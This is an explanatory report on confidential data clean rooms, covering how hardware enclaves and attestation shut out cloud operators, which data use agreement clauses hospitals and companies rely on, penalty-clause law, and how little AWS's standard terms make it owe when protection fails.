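# Contracts, courts and hardware in confidential data clean rooms, and what could replace legal enforcement between states

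## What is a confidential clean room, and who has to trust whom?

A data clean room is a computing service in which several parties analyse their data together, under rules on which computations may run and what data may leave. Each party wants an answer that depends on everyone's data, without giving its own data away. Advertisers are the main users. For example, a brand matches its customer list against a retailer's purchase records to learn whether a campaign led to sales. Hospitals, banks and government departments also use clean rooms. The name comes from the dust-free rooms where manufacturers make computer chips.

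The practice predates clean-room software. In a taxonomy for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, Massey (2024) describes early arrangements in which companies pooled their records in one large database, ran the analysis they had agreed on and then gave up their access. They sometimes did this through a corporation created only for that purpose. Little except a contract stopped a participant from copying the other side's records while they were in the database.

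A confidential clean room uses hardware to keep the machine's operator from reading the data. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a processor normally works on unencrypted data, which whoever runs the machine can read. Confidential computing protects data during processing too. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers, defines it as protecting data in use by computing inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Such an environment is also called an enclave. It is a protected area of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, designed to keep out even the machine's operator.

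### A hospital, a company and somebody else's servers

Suppose a hospital holds ten years of patient records, and a company has written an algorithm that diagnoses heart failure from such records. The company needs to know how often the algorithm is right on real patients. Privacy law stops the hospital from simply sending the company its records, and the company will not leave a copy of the algorithm with the hospital because it regards the algorithm as its main asset. So each participant encrypts what it has and uploads it to the servers of a cloud company, the provider. The uploaded records and algorithm are decrypted only inside an enclave, and the only output is a report on the algorithm's accuracy.

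The University of California, San Francisco began building an arrangement of this kind in 2020 with Microsoft, Intel and the security firm Fortanix, according to UCSF's *Fostering health AI development with confidential computing*, and later spun the work out as a startup called BeeKeeperAI. Microsoft's *Accelerating healthcare AI innovation with Zero Trust technology* reports that in a June 2021 demonstration with two holders of patient data, the algorithm's owner could not see the data, the data holders could not see the algorithm, and BeeKeeperAI could see neither. In the commercial product, according to Microsoft's *BeeKeeperAI delivers the secure future of AI development with Azure Confidential Ledger* (2023), the enclave starts up in the hospital's own cloud account, and the system destroys it after the run. An announcement on Business Wire says the Icahn and Morehouse medical schools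 have since signed up to let developers test models on their data this way. All of these accounts come from the vendors and their partners.

### How the hardware shuts the operator out

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides one physical machine among many customers, and it can read and change all of their memory. An intruder who takes over the hypervisor, or an employee with enough privileges, can do the same. Cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, call these controls administrative rather than cryptographic, because the memory can still be read.

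The AMD technology in their title turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. A small security processor on the chip creates a new encryption key for each virtual machine. The memory controller, also on the chip, encrypts data sent to the memory modules and decrypts it when it returns, so the hypervisor sees only encrypted data. The hardware also raises a fault if the hypervisor swaps pages of memory or restores old contents. The hypervisor can still deny the enclave resources or stop it at any time, and AMD did not design the technology to prevent this.

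Intel's counterpart is TDX, and NVIDIA has extended the protection to the graphics processors that run AI models. Speed is no longer a major objection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of speed of about 1 to 3 per cent when well-configured servers ran large language models, and 10 to 13 per cent when eight graphics processors trained one. Purely cryptographic methods, which compute on encrypted or split-up data, avoid dependence on a chip maker, but *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary execution.

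### Attestation, step by step

Nobody can look inside an enclave, including the hospital. The provider could therefore claim to have started one but run the program on an unprotected machine, or start a real enclave with different software inside. Attestation guards against both by providing a statement, signed with a key in the chip, that identifies the software the enclave has loaded.

1. The hospital and the company agree on the software that will receive the records and the algorithm. Each builds it from source code, or gets an auditor to do so, and calculates the fingerprint that the chip ought to report. The build has to be reproducible: the same source must give the same file down to the last bit, or the two sides will never arrive at the same value.
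2. The provider starts the enclave, and the chip measures the software. On AMD's chips the security processor takes in the initial memory page by page. For each page it computes a new digest = SHA-384(previous digest, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions), where SHA-384 is a standard function that condenses any input into a short fingerprint. Because every digest contains the one before it, a single changed byte gives a different final value, and so do the same pages in a different order.
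3. The chip signs the final digest. The signing key derives from secrets that AMD fused into that particular chip at manufacture, and AMD publishes certificates that vouch for the key.
4. Each participant checks the signed report. It confirms that the certificates lead back to AMD, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off. It looks for a random number that it sent beforehand, which rules out an old report played back. Then it compares the measurement with the agreed value.
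5. If everything matches, the hospital releases the key to its records and the company the key to its algorithm. The report also contains the fingerprint of a public key that the enclave generated for itself, so both can tell that their secrets are going to this enclave and to no machine in between.
6. The program runs, the accuracy report leaves, and the enclave shuts down and takes its memory key with it.

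Software does most of this checking. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets a customer attach a policy to a decryption key so that the key works only for an enclave whose measurements match the policy. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* describes a similar process, which includes a test run on made-up data before all parties sign off.

The participant can let someone else examine the enclave's evidence. The usual terms come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues: the enclave is the attester, whoever examines its evidence is the verifier, and whoever acts on the result is the relying party. The choice of verifier affects whom the participant has to trust. In the set-up described in Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, a virtual security module signs the measurements, and a Google service checks them and issues the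 pass that unlocks the data. Both are part of Google's infrastructure, and the document excludes attacks on Google Cloud from its scope. A hospital that relies on this chain is still trusting Google for a step that AMD's chip can perform directly.

A matching measurement only identifies the software. If the agreed program contains a back door, the chip will still sign its measurement. The launch measurement on AMD's chips also leaves out whatever the enclave loads after it starts, unless the software already inside measures each new piece. Attestation can help to show that a developer did not get the test data through this enclave before the final run, but it cannot detect a copy obtained from an earlier project or a former employee. It therefore cannot support the claim, made by a BeeKeeperAI executive in Microsoft's account, that the platform can prove with "absolute certainty" that the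 developer never saw the data before that run.

### The other participant is inside too

AMD and Intel designed their enclaves to protect a customer from the host, but the hospital also has to worry about the company. Thijsman and colleagues point out that a standard confidential virtual machine assumes that everything inside it is mutually trusted. That assumption fails here, and attestation does not solve the problem, because the hospital cannot review an algorithm that the company keeps secret. A malicious algorithm could hide patient records in its accuracy report, or send them out over the network if the surrounding software allowed it.

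Two methods can narrow this gap. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used an enclave to test one of Google's AI models on an outside group's secret questions. Each side could redact parts of its code, and the enclave guaranteed that the hidden parts called only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. Thijsman and colleagues give each participant's code its own sealed compartment. A manifest fixes in advance what data each compartment may pass to which others, and the attestation covers both the manifest and the software. With either method, the hospital still has to check carefully what the approved report may contain.

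### Many clean rooms have no enclave

A product called a "clean room" need not provide any of this. The common commercial types that Massey describes rely on a contract and a set of filters to protect data, and in the simpler ones the analysis still runs over essentially raw data. The filters may limit which columns a participant can query and how often, or withhold any result that covers too few people. AWS Clean Rooms, for example, allows up to five participants and can restrict a partner to aggregate statistics and log its queries. AWS also offers an option that keeps data encrypted during some queries. On Snowflake, a data platform, each owner sets policies on its own data, such as which columns the others may use to match records.

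Such rules can give a participant real protection against the other participant, but very little against the provider, since the provider's own software enforces them on the provider's own machines. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that most clean room services do not preserve privacy by default, as PPC Land's *FTC warns data clean rooms not a privacy silver bullet* reports.

Microsoft sells, or is about to sell, a clean room built on enclaves. Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms* describes attestation at each step and a rule that every participant must approve any query that uses their data. But the analytics service is in limited preview, and Microsoft tells customers not to put personal data into it, so the hospital in the example would have to keep its records out or build on the underlying parts, as BeeKeeperAI did.

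### Who has signed what with whom

The two participants, the provider, the chip maker and the patients described in the records all have a stake in the example. According to Asad and colleagues, a user of AMD's technology trusts AMD for the silicon, the keys and the firmware, and trusts whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. Researchers have shown that such attacks work, so a provider willing to tamper with its own servers might not need AMD's help to get at the data. Trask and colleagues' argument that the provider and the chip maker would have to collude once an enclave is in place is therefore somewhat too strong.

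The contracts do not follow these lines of trust.

| Parties | Agreement between them |
|---|---|
| Hospital and company | A data use agreement: what the records, the algorithm and the results may serve, and what follows a breach |
| Hospital and provider | The provider's service terms; in the United States also a Business Associate Agreement, which health privacy law requires when a firm handles patient data for a hospital |
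| Company and provider | The provider's service terms |
| Provider and chip maker | A supply contract, to which neither participant is normally a party |
| Hospital or company and chip maker | Usually none |
| Patients and hospital | Consent forms and the hospital's duties under statute |
| Patients and company, provider or chip maker | Usually none; patients depend on statute and on the hospital |

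The hospital therefore relies on AMD's keys and firmware to protect its records, usually without having signed any agreement with AMD. A participant that uses Intel's verification service does deal with a chip maker, but only as a customer of that service. Patients have the most to lose but the least say, since they take no part in the attestation and depend on the hospital to check it for them, which it may not do. A platform company such as BeeKeeperAI is another party to trust, with its own terms for each side.

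Only the data use agreement deals directly with what the company may do once it has the report. AWS, a clean room provider, makes each participant responsible for judging the risk that someone could re-identify the people in the data, and recommends "appropriate legal agreements and audit mechanisms" where the data are sensitive. Massey finds that even the technically strongest clean rooms still need a careful contract.

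We therefore need to distinguish what the hardware prevents from what only the threat of legal consequences prevents. In the example, encrypted memory stops the provider's staff from reading patient records off a running server, whether or not anyone would sue them. But the hardware cannot detect whether the company uses the accuracy report, which it was entitled to receive, for a purpose the agreement forbids. Apart from its own scruples and reputation, only the legal backstop might hold the company back. This backstop consists of the contracts, statutes, regulators and courts that can punish or repair misuse the technology did not prevent. Two rival states could rent or buy the same chips, but they would have no court above them to do this.

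## What do the participants promise one another?

The data use agreement between the hospital and the company restrains the company only if the hospital would notice a breach, could prove it, and could reach the company or its money through a court. Some clauses state the promises. Most of the others are meant to help the hospital notice a breach, prove it or collect damages, but standard templates tend to leave these clauses optional or blank.

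### Where the wording comes from

General contract law has no rules made for data, according to the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, so the parties cannot be sure how a court would fill a gap. The Commission has therefore written model terms under the Data Act, an EU law on access to data. It approved a draft in November 2025, and the European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* gives 29 October 2026 as the publication date of the final version. The final version appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 November, according to a notice from CDE Universitat de València (2026), a European documentation centre. The terms are optional, and parties may change them. One set in the European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access* (2025) covers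 voluntary sharing between businesses, which is the closest match to the hospital and the company, though the final wording may differ in places.

Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Data Commons* is a template for contributors who pool data in a shared database. It assumes that nobody will contribute personal or proprietary data, so a hospital sharing patient data would have to add many terms.

In the United States, the law sets part of the contract. The University of Florida's *HIPAA Limited Data Set and Data Use Agreement (DUA) Checklist* (2017) describes a "limited data set" as patient information without names, street addresses, telephone numbers and other direct identifiers. A hospital may share such a set for research, public health or health care operations without the patients' written authorisation if the recipient signs a data use agreement. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*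 reproduces the rule, 45 CFR 164.514(e), and LSU Law Center's *HIPAA Data Use Agreement* lists what the agreement must contain: the permitted uses, who may receive the data, and the recipient's promises to keep to those uses, apply appropriate safeguards and report violations. East Carolina University's *NIH defined limited data sets and DUA* (2019) adds the duties to bind subcontractors to the same conditions and not to identify or contact the patients. The rule does not require an audit right, a deletion date or any sum of money.

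If the hospital wants an outside firm to strip the direct identifiers first, it also needs a business associate agreement with that firm, as Lathrop GPM's *Template Data Use Agreement* (2024) notes.

These texts do not settle whether promises about data bind a company that sees only the report its algorithm produces inside an enclave. The company could argue that it never received any data, because only its algorithm read the records. The European Commission's draft comes closest to describing this arrangement. It lets the parties agree that the data stay in the hospital's environment, or in a third party's secure one, and that the recipient's algorithm "visits" them there. Even so, the agreement should define the report, and any other output of the algorithm, as data it covers.

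### What the company may do

In most legal systems nobody owns a fact such as an accuracy figure, so much of the protection has to come from the **permitted purpose** clause. The European Commission's draft has a restrictive version, in which the parties list the authorised purposes and, separately, the authorised operations, and a broad version, which allows any lawful purpose but only for non-personal data. The list should be precise. ZwillGen's *Eight Clauses in Data Agreements You Should Avoid (If You Can)* (2015), a law firm's guide, warns against granting an undefined right to "model" data, because modelling can mean many things.

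A clean-room contract can define the permitted operations unusually precisely, because the parties can include the fingerprint of the agreed program. Running anything else on the records is then a breach, and the chip's signed statement is evidence of what the enclave loaded. Misuse of the report is harder to catch. The hospital can see if the company publishes the figure in a forbidden advertisement, but it will probably never know if the company's engineers use the report to find where the algorithm failed and retune it.

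The **ban on re-identifying people** also applies on a participant's own computers, where the participant could compare results with data from elsewhere without the hardware detecting it. The US government's contract for Medicare records, CMS's *Limited Data Set (LDS) Data Use Agreement (DUA)*, forbids attempts to identify or contact patients with the data "either alone or in combination with other available data". Because the attempt is a breach, nobody has to show that a patient came to harm. But someone still has to notice the attempt, and a search on the participant's own computers leaves no trace at the hospital. The ban on contacting patients is easier to enforce, since a patient who gets an unexpected call may complain. The Medicare contract also bars publication of any figure that describes between one and ten patients, and the hospital can check for that before the report leaves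 the enclave.

A contract binds only those who sign it, so if the company passes the report to an insurer, the insurer owes the hospital nothing under the agreement. The **onward transfer** clause in the European Commission's draft therefore forbids sharing data in any form, even anonymised or aggregated, except for uses that the parties list. Where sharing is allowed, the company must impose equivalent duties on whoever receives the data. An optional line gives the hospital the same remedies against that recipient as against the company. Without it, the hospital can sue only the company, which may have no money by then.

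The contract should cover takeovers separately. The Microsoft template forbids a party to transfer the contract without the consent of the contributors' committee, whereas ZwillGen advises companies to keep all their contracts transferable in case they are sold. A startup with one valuable algorithm will want a transferable contract. The hospital should at least insist that a new owner get the hospital's consent for any further use of the report.

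**Security duties** make carelessness a breach even if nothing leaks. Both the Microsoft template and the US rule require only "reasonable" or "appropriate" safeguards, so a dispute is likely to involve expert witnesses disagreeing about what those words require. The European Commission's draft has the parties list the measures in an appendix, and each party must give the other details of what it has done on request. It is much easier to prove whether a party took a named measure. If the agreement requires an enclave with a particular measurement, a missing or mismatched attestation report shows the breach without any argument about what was reasonable.

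Many agreements also cover **ownership of results**. The Commission's draft offers three choices: the recipient owns them, the parties own them jointly, or the recipient assigns them to the party that shared the data. It defines results as work products that intellectual property law can protect. A bare accuracy figure may not qualify, in which case the parties have to rely on the purpose clause. Microsoft's definition, by contrast, is very wide. It includes AI models trained on the shared data, provided that they contain no more than a trivial portion of it, and by default a party may keep using its results after the contract ends. A hospital that copied this wording unchanged could unintentionally allow the company to keep a model trained on its records.

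### Finding out, and having something to show a judge

**Breach notice** relies on the party at fault to report itself. It works best for accidents and outside intruders, where that party is also a victim, and worst for deliberate misuse. It is still worth including in the contract, because ZwillGen tells clients not to expect notice from a data partner unless the law requires it, which it often does not.

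What a party must report matters more than how quickly it must do so. Under the European Commission's draft, a party must report a breach of security that led to loss or unauthorised disclosure of data within 24 hours of discovering it. An employee who opens the report with a valid password and uses it for a forbidden purpose has arguably not breached security. The US rule is better on this point because it requires the recipient to report any use that the agreement does not provide for, though it doesn't set a number of hours.

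A report of a violation can also oblige the hospital to act. According to East Carolina University, a hospital that knows of a pattern of material violations must try to correct it and, if that fails, stop sharing data and notify the US health department. If the recipient is a hospital or insurer, breaking the agreement also violates the federal privacy rule. A software company usually falls outside that provision, so the contract matters more for holding it to its promises.

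For **deletion with proof**, the Commission's draft requires the recipient to delete all copies and backups, make sure that anyone it shared the data with does the same, and certify this in writing on request. The certificate can't prove that no copy exists, but it puts a named person's statement on file. If a copy turns up later, the hospital can show that the statement was false, which helps to establish that the breach was deliberate and may remove limits on what the hospital can claim. In the example, the records never leave the enclave in readable form, so the certificate mainly concerns the report.

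Of these clauses, only the **audit right** lets the hospital check for itself whether the company is keeping its promises. The Commission's draft makes it optional and limits it to the recipient's compliance with *security* requirements. Under that wording, an auditor could check who has passwords to the report but might have no right to ask what the engineers did with it. The company will not want the hospital's staff reading its development records, so the usual compromise is an independent auditor. The draft's terms for sharing trade secrets include a version of this, in which each side may commission its own report if it thinks the existing one is wrong. Microsoft's template leaves auditing for the parties to add.

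### What a breach costs

Unless the parties agree otherwise, the injured party has to prove its loss. Under the European Commission's draft, it can recover economic damage that the other side could have foreseen when it signed, and the foreseeability limit does not apply if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent. It cannot recover damage that it could reasonably have avoided. The restriction to economic damage is a problem for the hospital, because a patient's distress over a leaked diagnosis is not the hospital's economic loss.

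An **indemnity**, a promise to pay what the other party owes to outsiders, covers part of this gap. Under Microsoft's template, a party that breaks the agreement pays the others' damages, fines and legal fees when a third party brings a claim. If patients sued the hospital over the company's misuse, the company would pay. But the wording does not seem to cover the hospital's own costs before anyone has complained, such as sending letters to patients. ZwillGen complains that drafters often copy indemnities from intellectual property licences and forget to cover violations of law or losses from data breaches. The company can also pay only as much as its funds and insurance allow, so the hospital should ask to see the insurance policy.

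The **liability cap** limits the total a party may have to pay. Microsoft's drafters left the amount blank and suggest that some kinds of liability might have a cap while others have none. The European Commission's draft clauses for cloud contracts divide them in a way that two participants could copy. The clauses set no cap for intentional or grossly negligent breaches, or for using a party's data for a purpose it did not agree to. For ordinary negligence, the parties can choose a cap based on a risk assessment, annual fees or insurance cover.

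Annual fees are a poor basis for a liability cap in a one-off test. If the company pays the hospital €20,000, a cap of one year's fees limits liability to €20,000, however many patients a breach affects. If the cap has no exceptions, a company that stands to gain more than the cap from deliberate misuse could pay the full amount and still profit.

### When a fixed sum becomes a penalty

When an engineer looks up a patient, the hospital's loss is hard to measure in euros. The parties can agree on a figure in advance, which lawyers call liquidated damages. The hospital then has to prove the breach but not the size of the loss.

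Courts do not enforce every such figure. In *Dunlop v New Garage* (1915), Britain's House of Lords upheld a charge of £5 for each tyre that a dealer sold below the list price. The judges accepted £5 as a genuine estimate of the damage that undercutting did to the manufacturer, which nobody could calculate exactly. They distinguished it from a sum meant to frighten the other side into performing, which courts would not enforce, and they were suspicious of clauses that set the same sum for trivial and serious breaches.

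The UK Supreme Court widened the test in 2015, when it decided *Cavendish v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis* together. An English court now asks whether the sum is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in seeing the promise kept. The motorist in *ParkingEye* had to pay £85 for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had not lost £85, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other drivers.

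American courts tie the sum more closely to the loss. Many follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law. Under it, the sum must be reasonable given the loss that the parties expected or that actually occurred, with more latitude where loss is hard to prove. In both countries a clause that fails is generally unenforceable, and the hospital must then prove its actual loss. French judges can instead reduce an excessive sum and enforce the rest. Under the optional penalty clause in the European Commission's draft, the party in breach can likewise have the sum cut to a reasonable amount if it proves that the sum is "grossly excessive" compared with the damage.

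Suppose the records cover 10,000 patients. The hospital estimates that a leak would cost €40 per patient for letters and a telephone helpline, plus €100,000 for an investigation. The total is 10,000 × €40 + €100,000 = €500,000. The hospital could defend a fixed sum of about that size for a leak, especially if it attached the calculation to the contract. It could not easily defend the same sum for a deletion certificate that arrived a day late, so the agreement should set separate sums for different breaches.

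The rule against penalties makes it hard to deter misuse that is easy to hide. Leaving reputation and other sanctions aside, a fixed sum *S* deters the company only if *p* × *S* > *G*, where *G* is the company's gain from misuse and *p* is the probability that the hospital discovers the breach, proves it and collects the money. If the gain is €1 million and the probability is one in five, *S* has to exceed €5 million, ten times the estimated loss. An American court would probably call that a penalty. An English court might accept deterrence as a legitimate interest, but the hospital would need a good justification for a tenfold multiple. A fixed sum therefore spares the hospital an argument about the amount, but it cannot make up for a low chance of discovery.

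### Stopping the misuse, and choosing a court

An **injunction** is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Agreements often state that a breach would cause harm that money cannot repair and that the other side will not oppose an injunction, but judges still decide for themselves. Delaware's Court of Chancery has often treated such a clause as enough to establish irreparable harm, whereas other American courts treat it as one piece of evidence among several. The European Commission's terms for voluntary sharing do not contain the clause, but they let the injured party demand performance of the contract. Microsoft's drafters mention the clause only as an optional addition. The hospital also has to act in time, because a court can order the company to withdraw a product or delete a file but cannot make the engineers forget what they learned from the report.

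The clauses on **governing law and forum** settle which country's law applies and which courts hear the case. They avoid an early dispute over those questions, and the choice of law can determine whether a court will enforce a fixed sum agreed for breach. The European Commission's draft leaves the country blank and makes exclusive jurisdiction optional. It also requires the parties to go to a dispute settlement body before they may go to court, which could delay the hospital by days it cannot spare if a leak is under way. An exception for urgent court orders would solve that.

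A judgment from the hospital's home court is useful only if the company has assets in that country or courts elsewhere will recognise the judgment. If the company is abroad, arbitration may work better, because more than 170 states have agreed, under the 1958 New York Convention, to enforce foreign arbitral awards.

### Terms for the hospital and the company

The following terms combine these points for the heart failure example. The sums are illustrative, and a real agreement would need definitions and local legal advice.

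1. **Purpose.** The Company may use the Report only to assess the Algorithm's accuracy and to inform regulators of it. The Company shall not use the Report to train or adjust any model.
2. **Enclave.** The parties shall decrypt the Records and the Algorithm only in an enclave whose attestation matches the measurement in Schedule 1. Each party shall keep the signed attestation report for six years.
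3. **Patients.** The Company shall not try to identify or contact any patient, with or without other data. The Report shall contain no figure that describes between one and ten patients. The Hospital may inspect the Report for five days before its release.
4. **Algorithm.** The Hospital shall not try to copy or reconstruct the Algorithm. It may publish the accuracy figure after giving the Company 60 days to comment.
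5. **Other people.** Except as terms 1 and 4 allow, neither party shall pass the Report to anyone who has not accepted these terms in writing. If control of the Company changes, further use of the Report requires the Hospital's consent.
6. **Notice.** Each party shall report any use or disclosure that these terms do not allow within 24 hours of discovering it, whether or not security failed.
7. **Deletion.** When the permitted use ends, the Company shall delete the Report and all copies, and a director shall certify this in writing.
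8. **Audit.** Once a year, and whenever a party has reasonable grounds for suspicion, an independent auditor may examine the other party's systems and development records for compliance with every term. The auditor shall disclose breaches and nothing else.
9. **Losses.** A party in breach shall pay the other's losses, including the cost of notifying patients and of claims by third parties. A cap of €2 million applies to negligence. No cap applies to intentional or grossly negligent breaches, or to any breach of terms 1, 3 or 4.
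10. **Fixed sum.** If the Company discloses patient-level data, it shall pay €500,000, which the parties calculated in Schedule 2, in place of proven losses under those headings.
11. **Injunction.** The parties accept that money would not repair a breach of terms 1 to 5, and that a court may order the party in breach to stop.
12. **Law and courts.** The law and courts of a named country in which both parties hold assets shall govern disputes. Either party may seek an urgent order in any court.

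| Fear | Terms | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The company retunes its algorithm with the report | 1, 8 | The auditor finds traces in the development records |
| The algorithm hides patient records in the report | 2, 3, 10 | The hospital spots them during its inspection, or a copy surfaces later |
| Someone at the company identifies a patient | 3, 9 | The patient complains or an employee speaks up |
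| An insurer buys the company | 5 | The hospital hears of the sale, which is likely |
| Patients sue the hospital | 9 | The company has money or insurance |
| The hospital copies the algorithm | 2, 4, 11 | The company finds the copy and can show where it came from |
| The company conceals a poor result | 4 | The hospital chooses to publish |
| The other side refuses to pay | 12 | Its assets are still in the named country |

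Term 3 mentions patients, but they could not enforce it under these terms. Microsoft's template expressly denies outsiders any right to enforce the contract. English law and most American states would let the parties give patients that right by stating it clearly. Patients could then sue the company themselves, even if the hospital was unwilling to sue a business partner. The company would probably ask for something in return, since 10,000 possible claimants are a much larger risk than one hospital.

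## What does the cloud provider owe if the protection fails?

Under cloud providers' standard terms, the participants bear almost all of any loss. If a fault in AWS's systems exposed the company's algorithm, the company could usually recover no more than it had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, and the terms exclude the value of the algorithm itself. The hospital and the company each accept these terms separately, and their data use agreement with each other does not change what the provider owes them.

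### What AWS promises

AWS (2026) sets out its general terms in a Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June, and its Service Terms add rules for individual products, including Clean Rooms. In a separate document, AWS (2025) promises commercially reasonable efforts to keep Clean Rooms available and offers service credits when it falls short, which may compensate customers for an outage but not for a data leak.

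In section 1.3 of its Customer Agreement, AWS promises to take "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content". As with the "reasonable" safeguards in a data use agreement, a leak alone does not break this promise, and AWS would hold most of the evidence about the measures. In section 8, AWS provides its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. Section 2.3 makes the customer responsible for configuring the services properly and protecting its own content, for example with encryption.

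Section 92 of the AWS Service Terms, which covers Clean Rooms, forbids customers to use the service, or anything they learn from it, to identify a person unless whoever contributed the data allows it. The hospital benefits from this ban but cannot enforce it, because the company makes the promise to AWS and section 11.11 of the Customer Agreement denies outsiders any right to rely on that promise. AWS may suspend the company's account for a material breach but has no duty to do so.

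Everything else between the participants falls under their own separate terms, "if any", so AWS will run a clean room for two participants who have no data use agreement. AWS lets customers use the machine-learning part of Clean Rooms to support healthcare, but not by itself to make clinical decisions, and holds them responsible for any resulting liability.

### Is the Nitro statement a promise?

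AWS's EC2 virtual machines run on Nitro, a system of chips, firmware and a small hypervisor. In section 96 of the Service Terms, AWS states that its personnel have no technical means of reading, copying or changing a customer's content on these machines or on encrypted disks attached to them. It adds that it always logs the administrative commands its staff can use. According to AWS's *European Digital Sovereignty FAQs*, the section applies to every customer.

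Suppose an AWS employee found a way to read the company's algorithm. The company would argue that AWS had broken its contract, because section 96 of the Service Terms is a statement of fact in a binding document. Under section 11.2 of the Customer Agreement, the Service Terms prevail where the two conflict. On this reading, the specific statement about Nitro overrides the general disclaimer in section 8 of the Customer Agreement. Otherwise section 96 would have almost no legal effect, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make a clause pointless. They also tend to read ambiguous standard terms against the party that drafted them, which here is AWS.

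AWS could reply that there is no conflict, because section 96 describes how it designed the system and, under section 8, such descriptions are not warranties. Its drafting elsewhere gives this reply some support, since AWS appears to use explicit warranty language when it means to give a warranty. In an addendum for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centres in the EU, AWS (2025) "represents and warrants" that only qualifying staff in the EU operate the services. The same addendum states, without using those words, that staff outside the EU "do not have access" to customers' content.

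The customer seems to have the better argument, because section 8 disclaims "representations" as well as warranties, and a statement that staff cannot read the data is hard to describe as anything else. But no reported decision seems to address the point, and there may never be one, because customers who contract with AWS's main US company have to take most disputes to individual arbitration, where an arbitrator's reading of section 96 would not bind anyone else.

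Winning the argument would not bring in much money either. Section 96 doesn't mention remedies, so it doesn't conflict with section 9's limits on damages, which would still apply. A breach of section 96 would be more useful as grounds for ending the contract, or as evidence that AWS had made a false statement.

It is also unclear whether section 96 covers Clean Rooms. The section clearly covers a hospital that rents EC2 machines and builds its own enclave on them. But Clean Rooms is managed by AWS, and the section does not settle whether data inside it count as content "on" an EC2 machine. AWS's *Operator access* lists EC2, the key management service and three others as examples of services that give staff no technical means of access, but does not mention Clean Rooms. AWS's general policy, according to the FAQs, is looser and allows staff remote access to content if the customer requests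 it, or if AWS needs it to prevent fraud and abuse or to comply with the law.

A participant that wants section 96 to cover its clean room should ask for a signed amendment. An email from a sales manager would probably not be enough, because under section 11.2 the whole contract consists of the Customer Agreement and the policies it incorporates, which override any other written or spoken assurances. The same clause is a problem for anyone who relies on AWS's technical papers. In one of them, AWS says that no operator can bypass the Nitro restrictions, which is a stronger claim than anything in section 96.

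### What the outside reviewers checked

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security firm, to review its claims about Nitro. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) examines seven of them. The most important are that no employee can log in to the underlying machine, that no administrative command can reach customers' content, and that the machines run only signed software which no employee can install directly. The reviewers found that the design fully supported all seven claims, and judged that an insider who abused the system could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

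Redford and Kuan based these findings on interviews with Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and on documents that AWS showed them. They did no practical testing and did not examine in depth how AWS had implemented individual components. The hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the physical security of the data centres were outside the scope. They state that they cannot confirm that the system as built follows the design, or that what AWS's staff told them was accurate.

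The review is therefore good evidence that AWS did not design the system to let its staff read customers' data, but weak evidence that staff have no way to do so, since an attacker would look for mistakes in the parts that the reviewers left out. It also describes the system as it was in early 2023. Liguori's post, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quotes the main finding with its qualifier, "as a matter of design", but also claims that no operator can circumvent the controls, which is more than a review of documents can support.

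Nitro also differs from the AMD technology described earlier in who designs the hardware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, AWS designed the main chips on the Nitro cards itself. Attestation from AWS's enclaves is therefore less reassuring to a customer who distrusts AWS, because AWS designed the hardware that is supposed to keep AWS out.

### When a government orders disclosure

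Under section 1.4 of the Customer Agreement, AWS may disclose content when the law or a binding order from a government body requires it. AWS will notify the customer unless the law forbids that. If AWS hands over the hospital's records under such an order, it has not breached the contract and owes the hospital nothing for the disclosure.

AWS commits to more for customers of its European Sovereign Cloud. It will try to redirect the requesting authority to the customer, use all legally valid efforts to challenge orders that conflict with EU law, and disclose only the minimum if it loses. But the addendum allows disclosure if those steps fail.

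AWS also maintains that nobody can reach data running in EC2, even to fulfil a law enforcement request. The exception in section 1.4 still matters if this is true, because the records may be in storage before the analysis and the report may be stored afterwards. If the hospital encrypts both and holds the keys outside AWS, an order to AWS should yield only unreadable files.

A harder case is an order to change the system itself. Redford and Kuan expressly give no assurance about later changes to design or policy, whether AWS chooses to make them or is compelled to. Section 1.4 does not commit AWS to shutting the service down rather than complying. A participant that fears the provider's home government should therefore not rely on the contract for protection.

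### A $20 million loss in numbers

Suppose the company paid AWS $50,000 for Clean Rooms over the past year, and a leak caused by AWS's negligence costs the company an algorithm worth $20 million. Two clauses determine what it can recover. Section 9.1 of the Customer Agreement excludes several kinds of loss, including indirect loss, lost profits and "the value of your content". Section 9.2 caps the rest at what the customer paid, during the previous twelve months, for the services that gave rise to the liability. So

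*R* = min(*D*, *F*),

where *R* is the most the company can recover, *D* is the part of its loss that section 9.1 does not exclude, and *F* is the twelve months' fees.

With *F* = $50,000, the company can recover at most $50,000 of its $20,000,000 loss, or 0.25 per cent. It may well get less, because the value of the algorithm and the profits from it do not count towards *D*. If the only other loss is a $30,000 bill from investigators, the company can recover at most $30,000, and AWS could argue that even this was an indirect loss.

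The cap also depends on who pays the bill. Participants in an AWS clean room can agree on which of them will pay for the computing, and since May they have been able to reassign particular costs, such as queries or model training, after the collaboration starts (AWS, 2026). If the hospital pays for every run and the company has spent only $500 on Clean Rooms, the company's cap is $500. The company might argue that its fees for storage or other AWS services should also count if those services contributed to the leak. Its spending on unrelated AWS products does not count.

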